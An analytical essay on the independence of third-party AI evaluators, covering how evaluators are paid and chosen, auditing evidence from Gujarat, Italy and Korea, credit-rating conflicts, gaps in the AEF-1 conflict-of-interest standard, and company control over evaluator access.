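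Suppose a bad report raises the auditor's chance of dismissal by 50 percentage points, the client brings in $2 million of profit a year, and the discount rate is 10%. The future profits are worth $20 million today, so honesty costs the auditor an expected $10 million. If exposure for hiding problems would cost $50 million, honesty is more profitable only when the chance of exposure is above 20%. If a regulator assigns the auditor instead, a bad report doesn't raise the chance of dismissal (*d* is zero), so honesty costs nothing, even though the company still pays the same fee.

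DeAngelo thought large audit firms would be more independent, because a firm caught cheating for one client could lose all the others. If every client is worth $20 million, a firm with 50 clients risks $980 million, and a 1% or so chance of exposure is enough to keep it honest. A firm with five clients risks only $80 million and needs a 12.5% chance. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, likewise treats the spread of fees across many clients as the main private safeguard. That is discouraging for AI, where a specialist evaluator has only a handful of possible clients. (Simunic and Stein point out that nobody had actually shown that audits get cheaper with experience, on which DeAngelo's argument rests.)

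The model leaves out three important things. Honest work takes effort, and an assigned auditor on a fixed fee has no reason to lie but may also have no reason to test anything. The client may also buy other services from the auditor. If a regulator assigned Accenture to evaluate Anthropic, Accenture would still have its joint business with Anthropic to lose. Bias can also be unconscious. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* argues that professionals who aren't corrupt still make biased judgements when their own interests are involved. An auditor who never thinks about dismissal may still feel well disposed towards whoever pays.

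### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that auditors respond to these incentives comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its dirtier factories to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

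The experiment covered all 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to this kind of audit. About half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat $900 from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate earned $700.

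Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particles in the air, they reported 93% of plants as within the limit and 73% in a narrow band just below it, where a reading is low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious. Re-checks found 59% of plants over the limit.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still placed too many plants just below the limit. Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. This is consistent with how the regulator usually reserved its worst penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far over the limit. The share of plants within the limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants also raise the estimate of the average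 fall, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they can't say how much each contributed. They can rule out that the new rules only attracted better auditors, because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new rules. The bonus also seems to have mattered, because reported pollution jumped when it began. Re-checks may also have had a separate effect, since firms that had recently had one became more accurate even at plants under the old rules.

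The experiment doesn't separate the effect of choosing an auditor from the effect of paying one, because plants under the new rules did neither. Their auditors were assigned to them and paid from a central pool of money raised for the study. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that the parts would work alone. If auditors were paid from a central pool but not assigned, plants could still shop for a lenient one. If audits were re-checked but auditors weren't assigned, those known for leniency would still win business. If auditors were assigned but paid a low fee, they couldn't afford to do the tests.

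### Changing who chooses

An Italian reform came closer to changing only how auditors were chosen. In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli (2022) studied the auditors who check and advise on town budgets. Mayors used to choose them. From December 2012, local offices of the Interior Ministry drew names by computer as each auditor's three-year term ended. The national rules on auditors' pay stayed the same. Because the terms ended at different times for historical reasons, Vannutelli could compare towns that already had a randomly drawn auditor with similar towns still waiting for one.

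After the reform, the share of auditors who lived in the town they audited fell from 31% to almost zero, and the share who had the same surname as a local politician fell from 7% to 1%. Towns with randomly drawn auditors increased their debt repayments by 9% and their budget surpluses by 8%. They did this by collecting over 20% more property tax, mostly from property they discovered had gone untaxed, and they did not cut spending.

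One comparison tests the dismissal model fairly directly. Under the old system a mayor could reappoint an auditor once, so auditors had much more reason to please the mayor in their first term than in their second. The reform had a bigger effect where it replaced a first-term auditor, as the model predicts, though Vannutelli calls this evidence suggestive. Friendship probably mattered as well as fear of not being reappointed, because the improvement came mainly from towns whose new auditor lived at least an hour away. The study measures the towns' finances rather than the accuracy of the auditors' reports, and better advice could explain part of the improvement.

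South Korea's regulator assigns auditors to some companies, which still pay the fees, and the results are much less clear. *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?*, a 2009 study of the Korean rule, found that companies with assigned auditors relied less on accounting adjustments that managers can use to inflate profits. But Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021), in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, compared the same companies in periods with and without an assigned auditor. They found no improvement in those adjustments, the hours auditors worked, how often auditors qualified their opinions or how often companies met their profit targets. They question whether a client's power to hire and fire auditors threatens independence at all.

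In 2019, Korea introduced a rule under which a company chooses its auditor for six years and the regulator then chooses for three. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, link the rule to better accounts. *주기적 지정제도의 3년간 성과에 관한 연구*, a study of the rule's first three years, found that audit quality fell on average after the regulator assigned an auditor. It rose only at companies that had previously kept the same auditor for roughly six years or more.

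The model offers one way to reconcile the findings from Korea and Gujarat. The auditor of a listed company already risks lawsuits and penalties if a fraud comes out. Many such auditors may already have had more to lose from leniency than from honesty, in which case setting *d* to zero wouldn't change what they report. In Gujarat the regulator barely read the audits, so auditors had almost nothing to lose by being lenient.

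Korean companies have another explanation, which is that the benefit comes from replacing the auditor, whoever picks the replacement. Their evidence, according to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*, is that in the year before the new auditor arrived, suspicious accounting adjustments fell to zero at companies due to be assigned one. They may be right, because an auditor who knows that another firm will soon go through its files in effect expects its work to be re-checked.

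Assignment does seem to make accounts more believable. *Assigned Auditors and Market Valuation* found that between 1994 and 2002, Korean investors responded more favourably to profits when an assigned auditor had checked them. So assignment could make auditors appear more independent even where it does little to increase their actual independence.

### Credit ratings

People who distrust scrutiny paid for by the company under review often point to credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Until about 1970, investors paid for ratings by subscribing to the agencies' publications. The agencies then began charging the companies that issued the bonds. The economist Lawrence White's 2010 history of the agencies gives several possible reasons, including the spread of photocopiers, which let investors share a publication that only one of them had bought.

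Moody's started charging corporate issuers a few years before Standard & Poor's (S&P), which switched in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie used this difference in timing in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). While S&P still charged investors, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the gap with Moody's disappeared. The increase occurred only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

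This is good evidence that the issuer-pays model inflates ratings. But the issuer became the agency's customer when it started paying, so the study can't separate the effect of payment from the effect of the agency's fear of losing business. Two other studies cited by Duflo and colleagues suggest that the fear matters. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the staff who monitored complex debt securities judged them more accurately than the business-side staff who rated them, though issuers' fees supported both teams.

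Choice can also inflate ratings without putting any pressure on the raters. Before 2008, a bank selling mortgage-backed securities could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and pay only for the ratings it used. Suppose three agencies are honest, but each has an independent 20% chance of being too generous by mistake. The chance that at least one is too generous is 49%, and the bank can publish that rating. An AI company can get the same effect from unbiased evaluators by commissioning several evaluations and citing the most favourable one.

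White also explains why the problem was worse with mortgage securities than with ordinary corporate bonds. Thousands of companies issue bonds, and an agency can survive losing one of them. A few investment banks produced most of the mortgage securities, and each could threaten to take all its business elsewhere. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had given its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Poor models and the collapse in house prices contributed too, so shopping was not the only cause. But frontier AI companies resemble those investment banks in that there are very few of them.

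In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the agencies that required payment upfront. An agency then lost less money by giving an unwelcome opinion, but the banks could still choose which agency to use. In May 2010, the Senate voted 64–35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken to create a board under the SEC that would assign an agency to give each new security of this kind its first rating. The issuer would still have paid, so the amendment would have tested almost exactly the arrangement at issue here, with the company paying and an outsider choosing. House and Senate negotiators replaced the plan with a study. The SEC reported in 2012, held a public discussion in 2013 and did not set up the board. Critics had argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that investors would treat an assigned rating as one the government had approved.

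### Assigning evaluators to AI companies

Assigning evaluators by lottery requires a large pool. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and almost 14,000 new auditors joined the Italian list. The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members, and few of them could do every kind of test. If five can assess a model's hacking ability and two of those have a conflict of interest, only three are left in the draw. Each of the three can expect to evaluate the same company again soon, and their staff may hope to work there. Random assignment removes the fear of losing one contract, but not these other reasons to please the company. A rule against selling the company anything else for several years would help. It would exclude Accenture from the draw for Anthropic, for example, but each exclusion also shrinks the pool.

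The Gujarat auditors also had set limits to check against, such as 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre of air, whereas AI evaluators mostly have no agreed limit. Kalkar and colleagues point out that frontier AI companies largely decide what evaluators assess, what becomes public and how to interpret the results, as well as who does the tests and who pays. A company that can no longer choose its evaluator could still steer any evaluator, friendly or hostile, towards an easy question. Whoever assigns the evaluator therefore has to set the scope of the work too.

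Re-checks are harder still. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney with the same equipment about ten days later. Some AI tests, such as a fixed set of questions, are as easy to repeat. But Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, so the company would have to preserve an exact copy of the system the evaluator tested. And if a second team breaks a safeguard that the first team couldn't, the second team may only have had a better idea. A bonus for matching the second team's results, like the one in Gujarat, might encourage evaluators to stick to predictable tests.

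Re-checkers could more easily confirm that an evaluator ran the tests it reported, by reading its logs. This would matter because skipped readings were probably a large part of the problem in Gujarat.

### Why a company's choice might improve quality

Some people think companies should choose because they know what expertise they need. A company worried about biological weapons can hire biologists, whereas a lottery might send it specialists in computer security. A later version of the Italian study gives this view some support. Vannutelli reports that the benefits of random assignment increased with the auditor's expertise, and suggests that removing bias this way may mean losing information. In a survey reported in Asia Business Daily's *FSS Notifies Designated Auditors to 1,469 Companies*, Korean companies complained that assigned auditors charged too much, disagreed with their predecessors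 and made unreasonable demands for documents, with little gain in quality. Companies might say this about any strict audit, but the complaints could also be accurate.

Outsiders can also learn something about a company from the auditor it chooses. Simunic and Stein note that a company often replaces its local accountant with a well-known national firm when it first sells shares to the public. Investors can't easily judge an audit, so the company relies on the auditor's reputation. If a lottery had picked the same firm, investors would learn nothing from that about the company's honesty. Competition may also lead to better tests, because an evaluator that invents one can win more clients.

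Auditors compete to provide whatever the buyer wants. In Gujarat, competition drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing the work. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors there with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, so some plants apparently wanted a real audit. There were far too few of these plants to keep auditors honest in the rest of the market.

Most of the benefits of choice can be kept when someone other than the company chooses. A fund administrator could pick evaluators for their skill, or draw lots among skilled evaluators only. Italy did the latter for its municipal auditors. To enter the draw for a town of more than 15,000 people, an auditor needed ten years as a certified accountant and at least two earlier municipal appointments. The administrator could also make assignments last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex work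 where an auditor needs time to learn about the client. A company that wants to show its honesty could still hire an evaluator known for strictness in addition to the assigned one.

### A trial with AI evaluators

The six companies that signed the White House accord are too few for a trial like Gujarat's, because assigning auditors to half of them would mean comparing three companies with three. Researchers could instead randomise individual assessments of models with planted faults, as in the experiment on payment above. They could start from laboratory experiments with simulated audit markets. Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, found that auditors violated independence less often when investors rather than managers had the power to hire and fire them. Hurley, Mayhew and Obermire (2019), in *Realigning Auditors' Accountability*,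 varied whether a manager or an independent third party hired the auditor.

In the AI version, the developer would pay the same fee for every assessment, so any difference in results would come from the other rules. For half of the assessments, the developer's product team would choose the evaluator and decide whether to rehire it. For the rest, an outside body would pick a qualified evaluator at random. Half of the assessments in each group would also have a one-in-five chance of being re-checked, and evaluators found to have reported tests they never ran would get no more work in the trial.

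| Assessments of faulty models | No re-checks | One-in-five chance of a re-check |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses | 40 | 40 |
| An outside body draws lots | 40 | 40 |

Each row and each column contains 80 assessments, as many as each group in the payment experiment. The trial could therefore detect an effect of the same size from either the choice of evaluator or the lack of re-checks. Testing whether assignment works only with re-checks would take about four times as many assessments.

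The threat of dismissal has to be real, so the trial should run for several rounds, with enough money in later rounds that evaluators care about being rehired. The product team should also have something to lose, such as a bonus for getting its model approved on time. Researchers could then measure *d* directly by comparing how often teams dropped evaluators after harsh reports and after mild ones. Evaluators would have to know before each job whether a re-check was possible, because in Gujarat the effect of re-checks seems to have spread to plants that weren't supposed to have them.

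If assigned evaluators found more of the faults than evaluators chosen by the companies, a legislature could still make companies pay but no longer let them choose. Assigned evaluators might instead find fewer because companies are good at picking skilled evaluators, in which case a lottery would be a poor way to assign them.

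## Whether disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules work

A lottery for assigning evaluators needs rules on which ties disqualify an evaluator. The best-known rules are AEF-1, which Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues published in December 2025 as *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Conrad Stosz is head of governance at Transluce, which founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Other authors work at METR and SecureBio. Evaluators therefore wrote the standard for their own independence, and they also fill in its checklist themselves.

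### What AEF-1 forbids and what it lets evaluators disclose

Much of AEF-1 is about whether an evaluator can do the job. As *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* summarises it, the evaluator must at least be free to ask the model any question, and should ideally be able to examine its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough time and computing power to explore unexpected results, as well as control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of the findings.

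The rules about ties are in section 2. One of them is a prohibition: "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The standard also rules out pay that depends on the result. Ordinary fees seem to be acceptable, because Transluce wrote its policy to be consistent with AEF-1 and allows itself to sell evaluations to developers, provided that it discloses the payment. (It had sold none by November 2026.)

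For most other ties, AEF-1 relies on disclosure. Each evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it, and each evaluation must come with a clear statement of potential conflicts. The checklist includes specific questions, such as whether a competitor owns part of the evaluator, or whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. An evaluator partly owned by a competitor can still meet the standard if it tells readers about the ownership.

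Individual evaluators can be stricter. Apollo Research takes staff off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company, and refuses grants and investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Transluce also removes people with a significant financial interest, including one held through a spouse or dependant.

### The open letter

In an open letter of 18 September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, the AI Evaluator Forum asked the companies to meet five conditions. Embedded evaluators should be meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. Each company should admit several evaluators with different expertise and let them say where they disagree. The evaluators should be open about their methods, access and terms. Companies should not retaliate against them for unflattering findings, and their funding should be secure enough for them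 to trust that companies won't. They should have the same level of access as the company's own highly privileged employees.

More than 100 people signed at first, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the total later passed 200. The signatories also include the heads of Transluce, Guidelight and SaferAI, whose organisations could gain work if companies accepted the conditions.

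The letter is stricter than AEF-1 on business ties. It says embedded evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on the day the letter came out, although Accenture's joint business with Anthropic plainly breaks that condition. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the company's own criteria, including that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially or operationally. It also listed Accenture as an evaluator, alongside METR and SecureBio. Nobody enforces the letter, so a company can agree with its principles and interpret them loosely.

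### Past jobs and future ones

Bak-Coleman's essay of 3 December 2026 describes five gaps in AEF-1. The clearest is that the employment question covers only people who work for the company during the evaluation. Someone who left the company last month, just finished a consulting contract with it or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no.

Bak-Coleman describes two cases. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, where he worked on its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The AEF-1 checklist in that report doesn't mention his earlier job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o. Neither case shows that these ties changed a finding, and a former employee could as easily be too harsh as too kind. But *PNAS*, a leading scientific journal, asks authors to declare competing interests from the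 previous 48 months, and a similar rule would probably have covered both men.

The third example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). One of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR correctly answered no to the checklist's employment question and disclosed the job talks elsewhere in the report, so readers of the full report could still learn of the conflict despite the gap in the checklist. The evaluator worked on the assessment anyway.

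It isn't obvious which way an evaluator would lean if they hoped to work for the company they were evaluating. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, seemingly in large part because AI was helping. That is alarming to people who worry about losing control of AI, but it is also attractive to investors, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Readers couldn't easily check METR's reasoning because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Evaluators' personal ties matter more when readers have to take so much on trust.

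METR's own test is whether a fully informed outsider would trust the assessment materially less, and that seems likely when an evaluator is negotiating a job with the company being assessed. METR says it mitigates conflicts where possible, so it matters whether it could have replaced this evaluator. The professional code for American accountants requires an auditor who starts discussing a job with a client to report it promptly and leave the audit until the discussions are over. METR reportedly has about 35 staff, which makes replacing someone harder than it would be at a large accounting firm, but the evaluator could also have postponed the talks.

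### Control by a competitor

AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but the prohibition doesn't cover the company's rivals. If OpenAI controlled an evaluator assessing Anthropic, the evaluator would have to disclose any shares OpenAI held in it but could still call the work independent.

Something like this may already have happened. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire, an AI research company, would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any control. If it does still hold the stake, OpenAI's main rival owns part of one of OpenAI's assessors.

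The Forum's letter is better on this point because its wording, that evaluators should not be "owned or governed by frontier AI companies", also covers rivals of the company being evaluated. It's unclear whether a small stake counts as ownership.

Medical guideline writers have dealt with the same problem. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat a panel member's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a drug or device that competes with one the guideline discusses. The member can then join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations the tie affects. An AI evaluation could similarly let a conflicted expert help run the tests and have other people write the conclusions. This works when one person has the tie, but not when a rival partly owns the evaluator, because everyone in the organisation depends on the same owner.

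### Family and friends

Where AEF-1 covers families, it mostly covers shares. Bak-Coleman's invented evaluator, Andy, gave his shares to his sister, who is neither a spouse nor a dependant. A question about shares also wouldn't by itself reveal a spouse's seat on a company's board, as in the marriage that Curi reported in the Hugging Face investigation.

Friendships are even harder for disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules to handle. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also shared a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside, for example after living with or dating the people being audited, and concludes that METR can't meaningfully check Anthropic.

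The comparison is harsh but has some basis. The SEC's rule for auditors forbids a list of specific ties, as well as any relationship that would make a reasonable investor who knew all the facts doubt that the auditor could be impartial. In 2016 the accounting firm Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle charges that two of its partners had become too close to clients. One had a romantic relationship with a client's chief accounting officer, and the other had an unusually close friendship with a finance chief. So regulators can act on friendship, at least in extreme cases. AI evaluators would lose a lot of their expertise if they excluded everyone who has friends at a frontier AI company, but they could keep housemates and romantic partners of a company's staff away from evaluations of that company.

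### Access and donors

An evaluator may also soften a report because it wants the company to invite it back. Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 cannot address this, and that seems right, because a checklist can't record an evaluator's hope for future work. In its letter, the Forum tries to address the cause by asking for protection from retaliation. A contract that guaranteed access for several years would help more than a disclosure, since the evaluator would have less reason to please the company.

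The last gap is that donors can own undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Transluce chose to publish what share of its revenue came from Anthropic and OpenAI employees. Other evaluators may not, and the money can pass through intermediaries. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. A workable rule would require any donor who supplies more than, say, 5% of an evaluator's income to declare large holdings in frontier AI companies, and would require intermediaries to name the original donor.

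### How serious are the gaps?

Bak-Coleman's second essay assesses AEF-1, which people involved in the Forum had pointed to in response to the first. The Forum's best defence is that AEF-1 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, whatever the checklist says about particular kinds. Read literally, this requirement covers job offers, sisters and donors. Bak-Coleman makes the narrower claim that "no specific prompt" would catch Andy's conflicts.

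METR's record suggests that specific questions affect what gets disclosed. Under the same general duty, it disclosed one evaluator's job talks but left another's recent employer out of a checklist. Probably nobody meant to hide anything, since Cunningham's career is public. People tend to answer the questions they are asked, and adding one about the previous four years would take almost no effort. The six headings in *Audit Cards* are broader, but they also let the evaluator decide what belongs under them.

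The Forum admits in its letter that "far more work will be necessary" before embedded evaluators are effective. The gaps in the checklist would be easy to close, but most of the fixes would only add disclosure. It is much less certain that more disclosure would make reports more accurate.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested the effects of disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. They asked people to estimate the value of coins in jars seen briefly and from a distance. Each person got advice from someone who had examined the jars more closely. Estimators and some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, while other advisers earned more when it was high. For some of the pairs with a conflict of interest, the experimenters told the estimator how the adviser was paid.

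| What the adviser was paid for | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their advice by another $4. Estimators became more sceptical, but the gap between the advice and their own estimate grew by only $2.67, from $3.35 to $6.02, which didn't make up for the extra exaggeration. These estimators earned less than those who knew nothing about the conflict.

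There are two likely reasons. An adviser who expects people to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate. Advisers may also feel that, having warned people, they are free to pursue their own interests. The same three researchers found more biased advice after disclosure in later experiments that included estimates of house prices (*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, 2011).

Other experiments have produced results more favorable to disclosure. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) stated their result in the title, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms*, found that disclosure could reduce bias where advisers felt a strong duty to put the client first, as in medicine. Sah's result is more encouraging for evaluators who see themselves as working for the public than for a consulting firm whose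 client is the AI company.

The most useful result for AI is in *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014). In the coin experiment, the experimenters assigned advisers their conflicts of interest. *Nothing to Declare* let advisers choose whether to accept one. More of them refused when they knew that the people they advised would find out, so that they would have nothing to disclose. AI evaluators can often make the same choice by refusing a donation, for example, or having staff postpone a job interview. A disclosure rule may therefore help most before the evaluation starts, by making some ties too embarrassing to accept. It does little about ties that nobody can avoid, such as dependence on the company for access.

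None of these experiments involved professional evaluators, who would risk their reputations and other work by exaggerating. That risk should weaken the effect that Cain and colleagues found.

### What readers do with a disclosure

Disclosure can also do harm by making readers distrust good work. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim et al., 2012) sent American doctors summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The summaries varied at random in how rigorous the trial was and in whether they named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the US government's medical research agency) or nobody as the funder. Of the 503 doctors, 269 replied.

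The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones. Compared with medium rigour, high rigour roughly tripled the odds that they would be willing to prescribe the drug (odds ratio 3.07), and low rigour cut the odds by about a third (0.64). Naming a drug company as the funder, compared with naming no funder, reduced the odds by about as much as low rigour did (0.68). Company funding roughly halved the odds compared with NIH funding.

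This penalty was about the same at every level of rigour, but rigour had a larger effect than company funding. If the two effects multiply, a highly rigorous company-funded trial had about twice the odds of a medium-rigour trial with no named funder (3.07 × 0.68 is about 2.1). An evaluator with a conflict of interest can therefore win back trust by doing more rigorous work, at least with expert readers.

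The doctors had good reason to be wary, but those who marked down the rigour of a well-designed trial misjudged the source of the problem. The funding effect seems to come largely from selective publication, which a reader can't detect in a single trial.

Later studies suggest that many experts hardly react to disclosures. Buffel du Vaure and colleagues (2014) showed about 300 French general practitioners summaries of real trials with different amounts of information about funding and conflicts, and found no large difference in their confidence in the conclusions. *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a larger test at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, which gave some peer reviewers the authors' disclosures and withheld them from others. Across nearly 1,500 manuscripts, the disclosures made no detectable difference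 to the reviewers' ratings. If specialists reading a paper critically don't use a disclosure, a busy official reading a system card may not either.

Members of the public can react much more strongly, and adding respectable partners doesn't seem to calm them. In *Perceived Conflict of Interest in Health Science Partnerships*, Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) showed each American participant one of 15 research partnerships, which combined a university, a government agency, a campaigning group and a food company in different ways. When the company was involved, 77% of people said something negative about the partnership's ability to produce good research, compared with 28% when it wasn't. People judged partnerships with the company more negatively even when the partners included the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency.

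Besley and colleagues later described to people the safeguards that such a partnership had adopted, and found that this may do little to make the research seem fairer (*Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence on the Perceived Procedural Fairness of Risk-Related Research*, 2019). Pooled funds and firewalls might therefore protect an evaluator's findings well and still leave the public suspicious. People may feel differently about AI companies than about food companies, but probably not in a way that would make these safeguards more reassuring.

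### A test for AEF-1

These results suggest treating AEF-1's prohibitions and its disclosures separately. Bans on pay that depends on the result and on control by the company remove reasons to slant a finding, as does recusal for individuals who own shares. These rules should make evaluators more independent in fact, even if the public never hears of them. Disclosure leaves those reasons in place and mainly affects independence in appearance, which it can damage as well as improve. It makes evaluators more independent in fact only when it leads them to give up a tie.

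AEF-1 works if the ties it permits don't affect assessors' accuracy, and researchers could test this with models that have planted faults. They could record one set of test results for each model and give it to many assessors, which would be much cheaper than rerunning the tests each time. All the assessors would meet AEF-1, whose checklist doesn't cover the prospect of future work. Before a random half of the assessments, the developer would tell the assessor that it was considering them for well-paid work later in the year, and it would actually hire some of them.

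The test would need about 80 reports on faulty models in each half, as in the payment experiment. If assessors who hoped for work missed more faults, the Forum should forbid such offers during an evaluation. For half of the reports in that group, the researchers could also warn the assessors that the offer would be printed at the top, and then print it there. This would show whether disclosure makes assessors more careful or makes them feel free to be lenient. With only 40 reports on each side, though, it would detect only a very large effect, of nearly 30 percentage points.

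Other people would then read the reports and say how much they trusted them. The researchers would know how often each group of assessors had missed the fault, so they could check whether readers distrusted the reports by the right amount. Suppose assessors with offers found 70% of the faults and the others found 80%. A reader who learned of an offer should then trust the report slightly less. If most readers ignored the disclosure, or dismissed the report entirely, the Forum would do better to remove people with conflicts of interest from evaluations than to keep adding questions to the checklist.

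## Whether control of access matters more than money

An evaluator that refuses all fees and discloses all its donors can still depend on the company it examines. Only the company can let it test an unreleased model, read internal records or publish what it found in them. If this dependence affects findings more than money does, a levy or a pooled fund would change who pays but leave companies with most of their power over evaluators.

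OpenAI's older contracts show that a company can control a report without paying for it. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, some decline, and no payment depends on the results. But OpenAI also reviewed and approved what assessors published, and it mentioned no exception for those who worked for free. The contract excerpts make confidential both the contract's terms and anything an assessor produced with an unreleased model, so an assessor couldn't freely tell readers what restrictions it had accepted. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, OpenAI said it had the final say over what its system cards included from assessors' reports.

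In the model of auditors' incentives, the auditor fears losing its future profit from the client. METR makes no such profit, but it could lose its access. Losing access might eventually reduce its donations, because donors have less reason to support an evaluator that no company lets in.

### What METR says about its own incentives

METR described this pressure in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models. METR said its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this affected the design of the project and smaller decisions. For example, METR objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong case, and tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly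 defend and that mattered little to its main assessment.

That last admission is less damaging than it sounds, because careful researchers drop claims they can't defend. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the joint report. A more serious weakness is that any company could leave silently before it approved the use of its private information. If five companies joined such a project and the one with the worst safeguards dropped out, the report would cover the four better ones, and readers wouldn't know that a fifth had taken part. The industry would look safer than it is, even if everything in the report were true.

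METR's account is good evidence that the need for access influences an evaluator that takes no fee. It doesn't show that a fee would have influenced METR less.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* comes closer to comparing control of access with money. Across twelve African projects, evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the resources for them never had more than partial independence. But the study groups funding, computing power, data and access to models together as resources, so its results don't show which matters most. It treats a grant as under the evaluator's control while the grant lasts, but free credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them.

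### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team what it called "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their remit covers Anthropic's models, safety practices and risk management. They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

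Anthropic gave up the right to veto what METR publishes. It can still require redactions, but only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

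These terms are much better than the ones they replaced. METR published its review of another part of Anthropic's August risk report five days after the announcement, but did so under an earlier agreement. Anthropic could veto that review or redact any part of it, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic made no redactions.

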